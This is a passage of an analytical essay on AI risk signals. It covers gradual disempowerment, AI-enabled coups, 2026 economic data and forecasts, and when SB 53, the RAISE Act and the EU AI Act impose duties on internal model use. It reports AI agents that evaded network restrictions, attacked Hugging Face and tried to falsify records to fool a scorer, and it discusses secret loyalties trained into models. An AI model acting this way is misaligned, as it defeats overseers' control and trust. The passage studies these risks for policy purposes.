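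The two sides are close on short delays. In the Knight First Amendment Institute reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They object to measures meant to keep an ability from the public for years, such as licences for new models or a ban on open-weight ones. Like Toner, they expect such measures would have to become stricter as AI got cheaper. Controls on nuclear weapons have been somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, and Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Training a leading model takes many scarce chips, but running an already published one takes far fewer.

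Restrictions based on a reasonable fear can also do harm. The US government once controlled exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read all private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released such software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want a stronger justification for rules that act before anyone has demonstrated harm, that burden companies instead of attackers, or that bypass normal lawmaking.

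In principle, a precaution is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost, or

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the damage it would do and *C* the cost of the precaution. If delaying a model costs $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay pays for itself if it lowers the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure a difference that small. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such calculations are a poor basis for policy, since there is no record of similar events from which to estimate the probabilities. This is a fair criticism of precise risk estimates, but a government that allows the release is also betting on the size of Δ*p*.

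"AI as Normal Technology" prefers policies that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Some other measures it favours are riskier. It acknowledges that encouraging open-weight models would add to resilience if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. It recommends proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. That works for most policies, but a government can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

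In practice, few governments have paid for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. The think tank RAND offers governments a more self-interested reason to invest by treating managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between countries. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still described resilience as the most neglected defence. They announced a research organisation that will study self-improvement as well as the obstacles to AI's spread.

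### Services that fail together

Some harms do depend on adoption. Epic's sepsis tool could miss cases only in hospitals that used it, and its failures did not require any new capability. A mediocre system used in a thousand hospitals can do more damage than a much better one that nobody has installed. Narayanan and Kapoor give a more extreme example, in which one AI agent controls almost every consumer device and its misbehaviour destroys data on a catastrophic scale.

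The share of hospitals or power companies that use AI is only a partial warning, because it matters whether they all depend on the same model. If a share *a* of hospitals relies on AI, and supplier *i* has a share *sᵢ* of that market, the chance that two hospitals picked at random rely on the same supplier is

*a*² × Σ *sᵢ*²

Suppose 60% of hospitals rely on AI, each from a single supplier. If five suppliers divide the market equally, the chance that two randomly chosen hospitals rely on the same supplier is about 7%. If one supplier has 80% of the market and four others have 5% each, the chance is about 23%. Adoption is the same in both cases, but in the second, one bad update from the largest supplier could disrupt nearly half of all hospitals at once.

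Regulators should also know how long each service could run without its AI. A hospital that practises working on paper can stay open during a failure that would close one whose staff have forgotten how. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that automatically pause stock trading. They could add similar safeguards to other services before a failure, if they know which ones depend on AI.

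### Job loss and misleading wages

AI can't replace a group of workers until it has the necessary capabilities, and even then employers may take years to act. The number of people who have tried AI is a poor warning of job loss, as the 2024 survey of American adults shows. The share of working hours that involve AI is a better one, especially if statisticians separate hours in which AI helps a worker from hours of work it has taken over. Averages can still hide severe losses. By 2025, copywriters and translators had already lost many jobs, while most professionals were using AI as an assistant.

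Wages could give the wrong signal. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, illustrate a future in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 machine workers for every person, each as productive as a person at the tasks it can do, and that every task always receives the same share of spending. If machines do a fraction *f* of tasks, the human wage, compared with what it was before the machines, is

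*w* = (100 × (1 − *f*)/*f*)^*f*

| Tasks that machines do | Total output | Human wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 4.2 | 75% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 75% | 55 | 13.9 | 25% |
| 90% | 87 | 8.7 | 10% |
| 99% | 101 | 1 | 1% |

At first the machines make most things cheap and plentiful, and people earn more for the tasks that only they can do. Wages keep rising until machines do nearly three-quarters of all tasks. Output rises throughout, and everyone always has a job because the model has no unemployment. Of these measures, only labour's share of income falls from the beginning.

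In a real economy many people would lose their jobs along the way, and labour's share also moves for reasons unrelated to AI. But a government that watched only GDP and average wages could think all was well until quite late. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a drop in training and enrolment might be an earlier sign. Firms and students stop investing in a skill when they expect AI to take it over, so this drop may come before employment falls.

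### Gradual disempowerment

Mass job loss could also weaken people politically. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work these depend on. This process requires neither a sudden jump in capabilities nor an AI that disobeys its owner.

People have some control over institutions because they vote and spend, and also because institutions need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. If AI does this work, institutions lose a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. The comparison has limits, since Norway has a great deal of oil and is still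 a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil.

Attempts to repair one institution can weaken another. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but people would then rely on the government for income while it no longer needed their taxes. They could still vote, but they would have less to bargain with if an election went wrong.

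Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to keep AI under control, because firms with unreliable systems lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that firms that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. Both predictions could be right, because a company could keep its AI under control and still have no use for its workers.

One objection is that people would notice the process and use their votes or savings to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies enriched by AI would spend money to influence voters and governments, and that countries that held back could fall behind those that did not. Owning capital may not help for long either. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. These are reasons for concern, but they don't establish that the process is irreversible, especially in its early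 stages, when institutions still need people.

Capabilities still matter here, because institutions need people until AI can do most of their work well and cheaply. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The loss of influence might stop if progress did, but adoption would determine the timing if progress continued. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI through widespread use to people who lose their jobs and can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen after AI has entered society.

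Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy as a warning sign. By their figures, it had stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. They also propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and AI's role in courts, lawmaking and the security forces. GDP alone could be badly misleading, since the economy might boom while people lost their influence over it.

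Of these, the share of decisions made by AI tracks the danger most closely, but it is hard to measure because a manager who approves everything an AI recommends would be recorded as the person who decided. It would be more informative to ask how often people overrule the AI and whether the organisation could still function if they did so regularly.

### Seizing power with AI

To take over a country with AI, a small group would need a very capable system, and usually one in use in the government or the armed forces. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Plotters have always needed help from many people, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. AI could do the work of those people, and it might obey only one leader.

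Coups are harder when they need many people to cooperate, but AI could remove this protection. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 1,000 soldiers and officials, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient AI systems replace half of them, the chance is still below 1%. If AI replaces 900 of them, it is about 37%. The number of people who could still stop an unlawful order is therefore worth tracking, because most of the danger arrives late in adoption and a government might automate half its army without seeing any sign of trouble.

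The danger therefore usually begins once a sufficiently capable system exists and has replaced enough of the people who could refuse. Slow diffusion might delay that replacement, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and armed forces have reasons to adopt AI quickly that hospitals don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between countries to push governments towards early adoption, since nobody wants to face an automated army with a slower human one.

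Davidson and his co-authors also describe routes that depend less on adoption. A company with a large enough lead might build its own weapons or use its models to plan a takeover. Somebody might also train a secret loyalty into a model that governments later buy, and the model could behave normally for years until the armed forces depended on it. Inspectors would need to examine the model and its training before any army used it, because a check after the purchase might come too late.

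Restricting access could make this risk worse. If one company keeps its strongest model to itself, outsiders can't misuse it, but the company's leaders have an ability nobody else can match. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, such as different branches of government, so that no single person controls them. This would preserve some of the balance of power that Narayanan and Kapoor want from wide availability, without publishing weights that a terrorist could download.

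## The US economy in 2026 and the forecasts made for it

Harms that depend on wide adoption ought to show up in economic data as they develop, but the incidents of summer 2026 didn't. The US economy was growing quickly when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, though that growth had little to do with AI's capabilities.

### One quarter in two records

The table lists the incidents beside the growth figures for the same months. The April and September entries come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of past AI forecasts.

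| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | AI agents can do software tasks that take people three hours, with 80% reliability |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 25–28 July | Agents in a British government test act against real people |
| 14–19 August | Economists expect US growth of 2.5% in the third quarter |
| September | AI reaches 94% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and solves one of the Millennium Prize problems |
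| 29 October | The US government publishes its first estimate of third-quarter growth |
| 25 November | The government revises its estimate up to 4.3% |

Nobody could have dated the July attack from these growth figures. The first estimate of growth for that quarter came out more than 100 days after the attack and gave a single figure for all three months. The attack also did too little damage to affect national output.

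A fairer question is whether economic data showed that AI had become more capable, and so more dangerous, than a year earlier. Of the economic series, output per hour should respond most directly when AI helps people work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it had grown 2.1% over the previous year, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Someone who judged AI by productivity alone might have concluded that its progress had stalled.

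GDP growth of 4.3% would have given a better impression, but partly by accident. That is an annualised rate, and the economy grew about 1.1% from the previous quarter. Some of that growth came from building data centres for future models, and very little from using existing ones.

### Building AI and using AI

Companies' spending on AI infrastructure raises demand whether or not the resulting models are good, but AI raises productivity only if people use it to produce more with the same effort.

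Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated the effect on demand with FRB/US, a large model of the economy that the Federal Reserve uses. By the third quarter of 2026, American spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports. GDP is

*GDP* = *C* + *I* + *G* + *X* − *M*

where *C* is consumption, *I* investment, *G* government spending, *X* exports and *M* imports. Statisticians subtract imports because GDP counts only domestic production, as Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) explains. A company that imports a $30,000 server adds $30,000 to both *I* and *M*, so GDP doesn't change. Only a quarter of the 1.3% therefore adds to GDP directly, or about 0.3%, and Furman's full simulation gives the same answer.

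The stock market boom had a similar effect, because people spend more when their shares rise. Together, the data centres and the stock market boom raised GDP by about 0.6%. Both figures are totals since the building boom began in mid-2024, so the data centres alone added only a little over 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

Furman warns that this is only one model, and trade data suggest the import share could be even higher. But Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found the same pattern in the first three quarters of 2025. AI investment gave demand an outsized boost, but it contributed less to growth after they subtracted imports.

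The evidence on productivity is weaker still. Furman calls the signs of an effect "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge the effects small so far, and think the causes of the recent pickup in productivity probably predate generative AI. AI adoption was growing fast, but most firms used it lightly or not at all.

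Some of the measured productivity gain may come from firms working their staff and equipment harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for this and for how much equipment workers have. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to March 2026, compared with about 2.5% for ordinary labour productivity. These figures end before the summer, so they can't show what the newest models contributed.

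### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

AI is further advanced in programming than in most other work, so programming is a good place to look for the missing output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI already.

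The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

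Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderate growth in the number of new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to discover them.

The gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for missing review. For a single stage, and with the two inputs weighted equally for simplicity, output is

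*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the amount of code and *H* the amount of human review, both equal to 1 before AI. If AI doubles the code and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code rises to 2.8 times its old level, output rises by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A tenfold improvement in AI's coding speed could therefore leave almost no mark on output. Doubling both code and review would double output.

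The GitHub data mostly leave out software that firms write for their own use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) fills part of this gap with records from 718 firms. After these firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Coding productivity rose more than software output did.

Review slows useful work much more than it slows an attack. OpenAI's agents wrote code and ran it against Hugging Face without waiting for a colleague to approve it or a customer to install it.

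The lag in software output could end abruptly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks at later stages. If AI became good enough to do the reviewing, *H* would rise along with *X*, and years of improvement in coding might show up in the output figures within a short time.

### How the forecasts fared

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what had happened by October 2026, including his own:

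| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks AI can do with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
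| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Forecasters did worst on capabilities. Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, but AI did it 28 years earlier. Todd thinks one of his mistakes was treating a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%. If ability grows by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%.

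Superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, underestimated AI revenue, but Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, shows how different forecasting AI progress is from forecasting revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. Yet the scenario had the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

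Revenue can exceed such forecasts without much effect on GDP. Furman's figures imply a US economy of nearly $34 trillion, so the $100 billion would be only about 0.3% of that, even if American customers had paid all of it.

Most forecasters were right about GDP and employment, but these were easy to predict. Someone who expected AI progress to stall would have made the same forecast as someone who expected the advances that happened, so a correct growth forecast is no evidence that the forecaster understood AI.

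Economists were less accurate about third-quarter growth. In mid-August they raised their forecast from 2% to 2.5%, according to a Bloomberg survey that Zhang Yaqi reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, but growth turned out to be 4.3%. They had already cited AI investment and spending by richer households as reasons for raising the forecast, so they seem to have underestimated how strong demand was. Just before the official release, a running estimate quoted by Econbrowser showed equipment investment growing at an annual rate of 20.9%, up from 13.4% in the previous quarter. The economists' error is almost no evidence of how well anyone predicted what AI would be able to do.

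### Growth forecasts that state a capability

A forecast of GDP combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how the economy will respond. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, as well as AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. They asked for an overall growth forecast and then for forecasts under three scenarios for AI's capabilities in 2030:

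- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Their median overall forecast was 2.5% annual growth in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. For the rapid scenario, they expected 3.5% in the late 2040s, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%, while AI experts expected 5.3%.

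Anyone who disagrees with the probabilities can change them and keep the rest, because expected growth is

*E*(*g*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *E*(*g* | *s*)

where *P*(*s*) is the probability of scenario *s* and *E*(*g* | *s*) the growth expected in it. The progress of 2026 makes the slow scenario look much less likely than the economists thought. If we treat their medians as averages, growth outside the rapid scenario comes to about 2.3%. Raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% would lift overall growth from 2.5% to only about 2.9%. An economist could completely change her mind about AI and barely change her growth forecast.

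Conditional forecasts also make it possible to separate errors about AI's capabilities from errors about its economic effects. If AI meets the rapid scenario by 2030 and growth stays at 2.5%, the economists will have been wrong about how the economy responds. Low growth won't count against their view of that response if AI falls short of the scenario. Economists disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, whereas some researchers had thought they disagreed mostly about how capable AI would become. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the survey team's finding that differences between the scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts.

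The answers also give reason to doubt that growth would warn people in time. In his essay, Kokotajlo would count growth of about 9% a year as a real acceleration. The median economist expects much slower growth than that even after AI has surpassed people at most tasks, and so do most of the AI experts. If they are right, AI could become capable enough to take control from people before growth reaches 9%.

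### Cost, reliability and adoption

Karger and colleagues told forecasters to count a capability as achieved only when AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do it today. This condition is sensible for a growth forecast, but AI can gain dangerous abilities well before it meets that condition. Claude Mythos Preview first took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A 30% success rate would be too low for an accountant, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts at that rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

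A simple calculation shows what an employer has to consider. Measure every cost as a share of what it costs a person to do the task. Using AI saves money if

*a* + *v* + *e* < 1

where *a* is the price of the AI's attempt, *v* the cost of checking it and *e* the chance that it is wrong and a person has to redo the work. The figures below are invented.

| Case | AI (*a*) | Checking (*v*) | Redoing (*e*) | Total cost | Saving |
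|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 5% | 30% | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| The same model, free | 0% | 30% | 25% | 55% | 45% |
| A more reliable model | 5% | 15% | 5% | 25% | 75% |

Making the model more reliable nearly doubles the saving, while making it free hardly increases it. An attacker can often skip the checking and accept many failures, so the first model may already be good enough for an attack.

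The effect on the whole economy also depends on how many firms use AI seriously. If AI can do tasks that make up 20% of the economy's costs, and a quarter of firms use it for those tasks and save 40% on them, the total saving is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 2%. It would be 4% if half of firms did so. Spread over five years, the 2% saving is about 0.4% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in growth.

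Even this estimate leaves out bottlenecks like the ones in software. Firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work before they get the full benefit, and the Forecasting Research Institute adds in its summary of the survey that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build. Growth forecasts should therefore start from the date when AI becomes cheap and reliable enough for ordinary work, then add time for adoption and construction. Forecasts of misuse should start earlier, from the date when some company first has an AI with the relevant ability.

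### The money that pays for the next capability

GDP lags behind AI capabilities, but some financial data precede them, because companies must pay for computing power before they can train a model on it. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) made capital investments of over $400 billion in 2025, about four times as much as in 2020. Projections put their total for 2026 above $800 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, so $800 billion could pay for at most about 20 campuses.

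The same AI system can therefore affect GDP twice. Suppose a company starts building a campus in 2027 and finishes training a model there in 2029, and customers widely adopt the model by 2032. Construction and American-made equipment raise GDP from 2027, before the model exists. Any productivity gain comes mostly after 2032. In *Economic Outlook*, Levanon similarly distinguishes the demand that AI investment creates now from the capacity it adds later.

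Chip orders, data-centre construction and the finance behind them are better guides to new capabilities than total GDP. Revenue helps too, since it pays for some of the spending and attracts more investment. But these measures are only loosely linked to capabilities, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train models, and investors can be wrong about what the money will achieve. METR also found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, so much of it would not have shown up in spending data. Nor could financial data have revealed that the next model would be unusually good at hacking.

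The financial data are also getting harder to interpret. In 2026 the five companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. The companies now depend more on leases, joint ventures and private loans, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns that some of these arrangements hide what a company may eventually have to pay. A company's published capital spending may leave out a data centre it rents.

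Because AI companies depend on outside money, a loss of confidence could delay new capabilities. In Furman's simulation, an end to both the building boom and the AI stock gains would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, without a recession. The effect on AI development could be much larger if lenders stopped funding the campuses that companies need for their next models, though existing models would remain as dangerous as before.

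## When legal duties and company safety rules begin

Economic and financial data reveal little about a company's next model, so a government that wants to know about it has to ask the company. Laws and company policies determine when the company must answer, and when it must test the model or guard it against theft. Some of these duties begin at public release, and others while the model is still in training.

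### What testing before release can miss

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a powerful AI model just before release is too late to prevent harms that can occur while the model is still inside the company. Somebody might steal the weights, an employee might misuse the model, or the model might pursue goals of its own during training or internal use. Testing at that stage suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars, which hurt nobody while they sit in the factory.

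Theft is the hardest risk to stop once a model exists. A company can end internal misuse or misbehaviour by switching the model off, but the weights are still worth stealing. METR therefore wanted companies to secure their weights before developing more powerful models. It also wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to avoid building models whose risks their safeguards could not control.

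METR concedes that testing models before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It wants companies to continue this testing, and objects only to treating unreleased models as completely safe.

Events in 2026 supported both the argument and the concession. OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a pre-release test would never have happened. But SecureBio's pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to strengthen the model's own refusals of dangerous biology requests.

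### Where each law starts

Many laws attach duties to "deployment", which may or may not include internal use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be interpreted to mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. When a duty depends on a broad reading of the term, a company can dispute it while continuing to use the model.

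California's and New York's AI safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, avoid this problem. Both define deployment narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and impose separate duties for internal use.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
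| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In effect since 2 August 2025 | Strictest duties for models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill, introduced on 23 July 2026 | The most advanced models, with duties that depend on the developer's size |

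California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The framework must cover the theft of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

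Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the law never defines "extensively". The state receives the summaries without the underlying test data, and no independent party has to verify them.

New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is very similar but adds one duty that applies earlier. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's owners and contact people, not its models. The fine for failing to file it is $1,000 a day, which over a year is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company that has to file. Fines for other violations can reach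 $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

New York opened the registration portal for its AI safety law on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). By then, a stronger version of the law was already under discussion. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would let regulators examine how companies develop models, require independent audits and possibly limit the computing power companies use.

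The EU's AI Act borrows much of its vocabulary from product law, and many of its duties begin when a company places a model on the market. Under the accompanying code of practice, the company must then provide a detailed report on the model. Some duties begin sooner. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. Kwon and Casper add that the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life.

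Lawyers can disagree about whether internal use triggers the remaining European duties. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper consider the exemption for scientific research narrow. But a recital, a passage that guides interpretation, excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company whose model writes code for its commercial products would struggle to claim this exclusion, while one that uses the model only for AI research might have a better case.

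In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the draft would block state laws about developing AI models but allow those about deploying them. The states' internal-use duties would be especially likely to be blocked, because they apply before a company deploys anything.

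In return, the draft offered regular audits by licensed outside organisations and a federal transparency framework similar to the states'. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois's SB 315 only has auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. The Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

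Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its main elements include audits, incident reports and ongoing risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Such rules could apply to a company's test systems even if it never released the model. But no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

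### Six months of internal use

Suppose a company trains a model named Osprey with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company earns billions of dollars a year, has offices in California and New York, and sells its models in Europe. It starts training Osprey on 1 February 2027, lets staff across the company use it from 1 April, and releases it to the public on 1 October.

| Rule | Training (from 1 February) | Internal use (from 1 April) | Public release (1 October) |
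|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published framework, including security for unreleased weights | Review before extensive use; risk summaries about every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Public report on the model and its risk assessments |
| RAISE Act | The same, plus a disclosure statement before training starts | The same, but critical incidents within 72 hours | The same |
| EU AI Act and code | Notice to the Commission; a safety framework | Serious-incident reports; possibly more if internal use counts | Detailed report to regulators |
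| FRONTIER Act | Nothing unless it becomes law | Nothing unless it becomes law | Nothing unless it becomes law |

If the company counts three months from the start of internal use, California and New York receive their first summaries around 1 July. The public may learn nothing until October, because both states exempt these summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that SB 53 requires companies to publish their reports at release, whereas the EU has them report directly to regulators.

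A restricted release would make the public report due earlier. If forty outside organisations got access on 1 July to repair their software, that would probably count as deployment in both states, because the laws exempt outside access only when its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

Another federal bill, the 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have allowed six months of internal use without any enforcement. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators could demand code, data and weights under the bill, but they would first have to know which company to ask. If a company used a model only internally, nothing would alert regulators to it.

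Outsiders can see little of AI companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic's are a recent example. On 4 December the company published scores for three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November one was well ahead of its best public model (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). The public learned of all three because Anthropic chose to publish its data, but if the August model exceeded 10^26 operations and Anthropic followed the usual schedule, California should already have received at least one summary covering it.

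Incident reports may also miss important events. SB 53 was in force in July when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the attack may not have been a "critical safety incident". It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents evaded OpenAI's network restrictions and tried to falsify records, so a regulator could argue that the definition applied. OpenAI could answer that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer.

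Even a clearly reportable incident would have taken time to reach the state. The 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. A shorter deadline is of limited use if a company is slow to detect incidents.

### The companies' own thresholds

METR's January 2025 article named OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as policies that focused on testing before release. Later versions of these policies also contain thresholds that apply earlier.

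OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI placed its newest models at Critical for cybersecurity in late 2026, so under that rule they needed safeguards inside the company too.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety review before release once a model reaches a relevant threshold. For thresholds on automating AI research, it also requires a review before large-scale internal use. This matches the danger reasonably well, because AI research happens inside the company, but a model that is only good at hacking can also do harm while it is used internally.

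When Anthropic released a model it judged to have reached the biological-weapons level CB-1, it published that judgement. Its threshold for dramatically faster AI research depends on the company's own rate of progress, so the company can cross it without releasing anything. The risk report Anthropic published in August also covered an unreleased model.

Suppose the company finds on 1 April that Osprey is dangerously good at hacking but can't yet automate research:

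- Under OpenAI's rule, the main safeguards are due by 1 October if Osprey is at High, and immediately if it is at Critical.
- Under Google DeepMind's, a safety review is due before 1 October. One would have been due before large-scale internal use if Osprey had reached a research threshold.
- If the company followed Anthropic's recent practice, it would cover Osprey in its next risk report, possibly before release.

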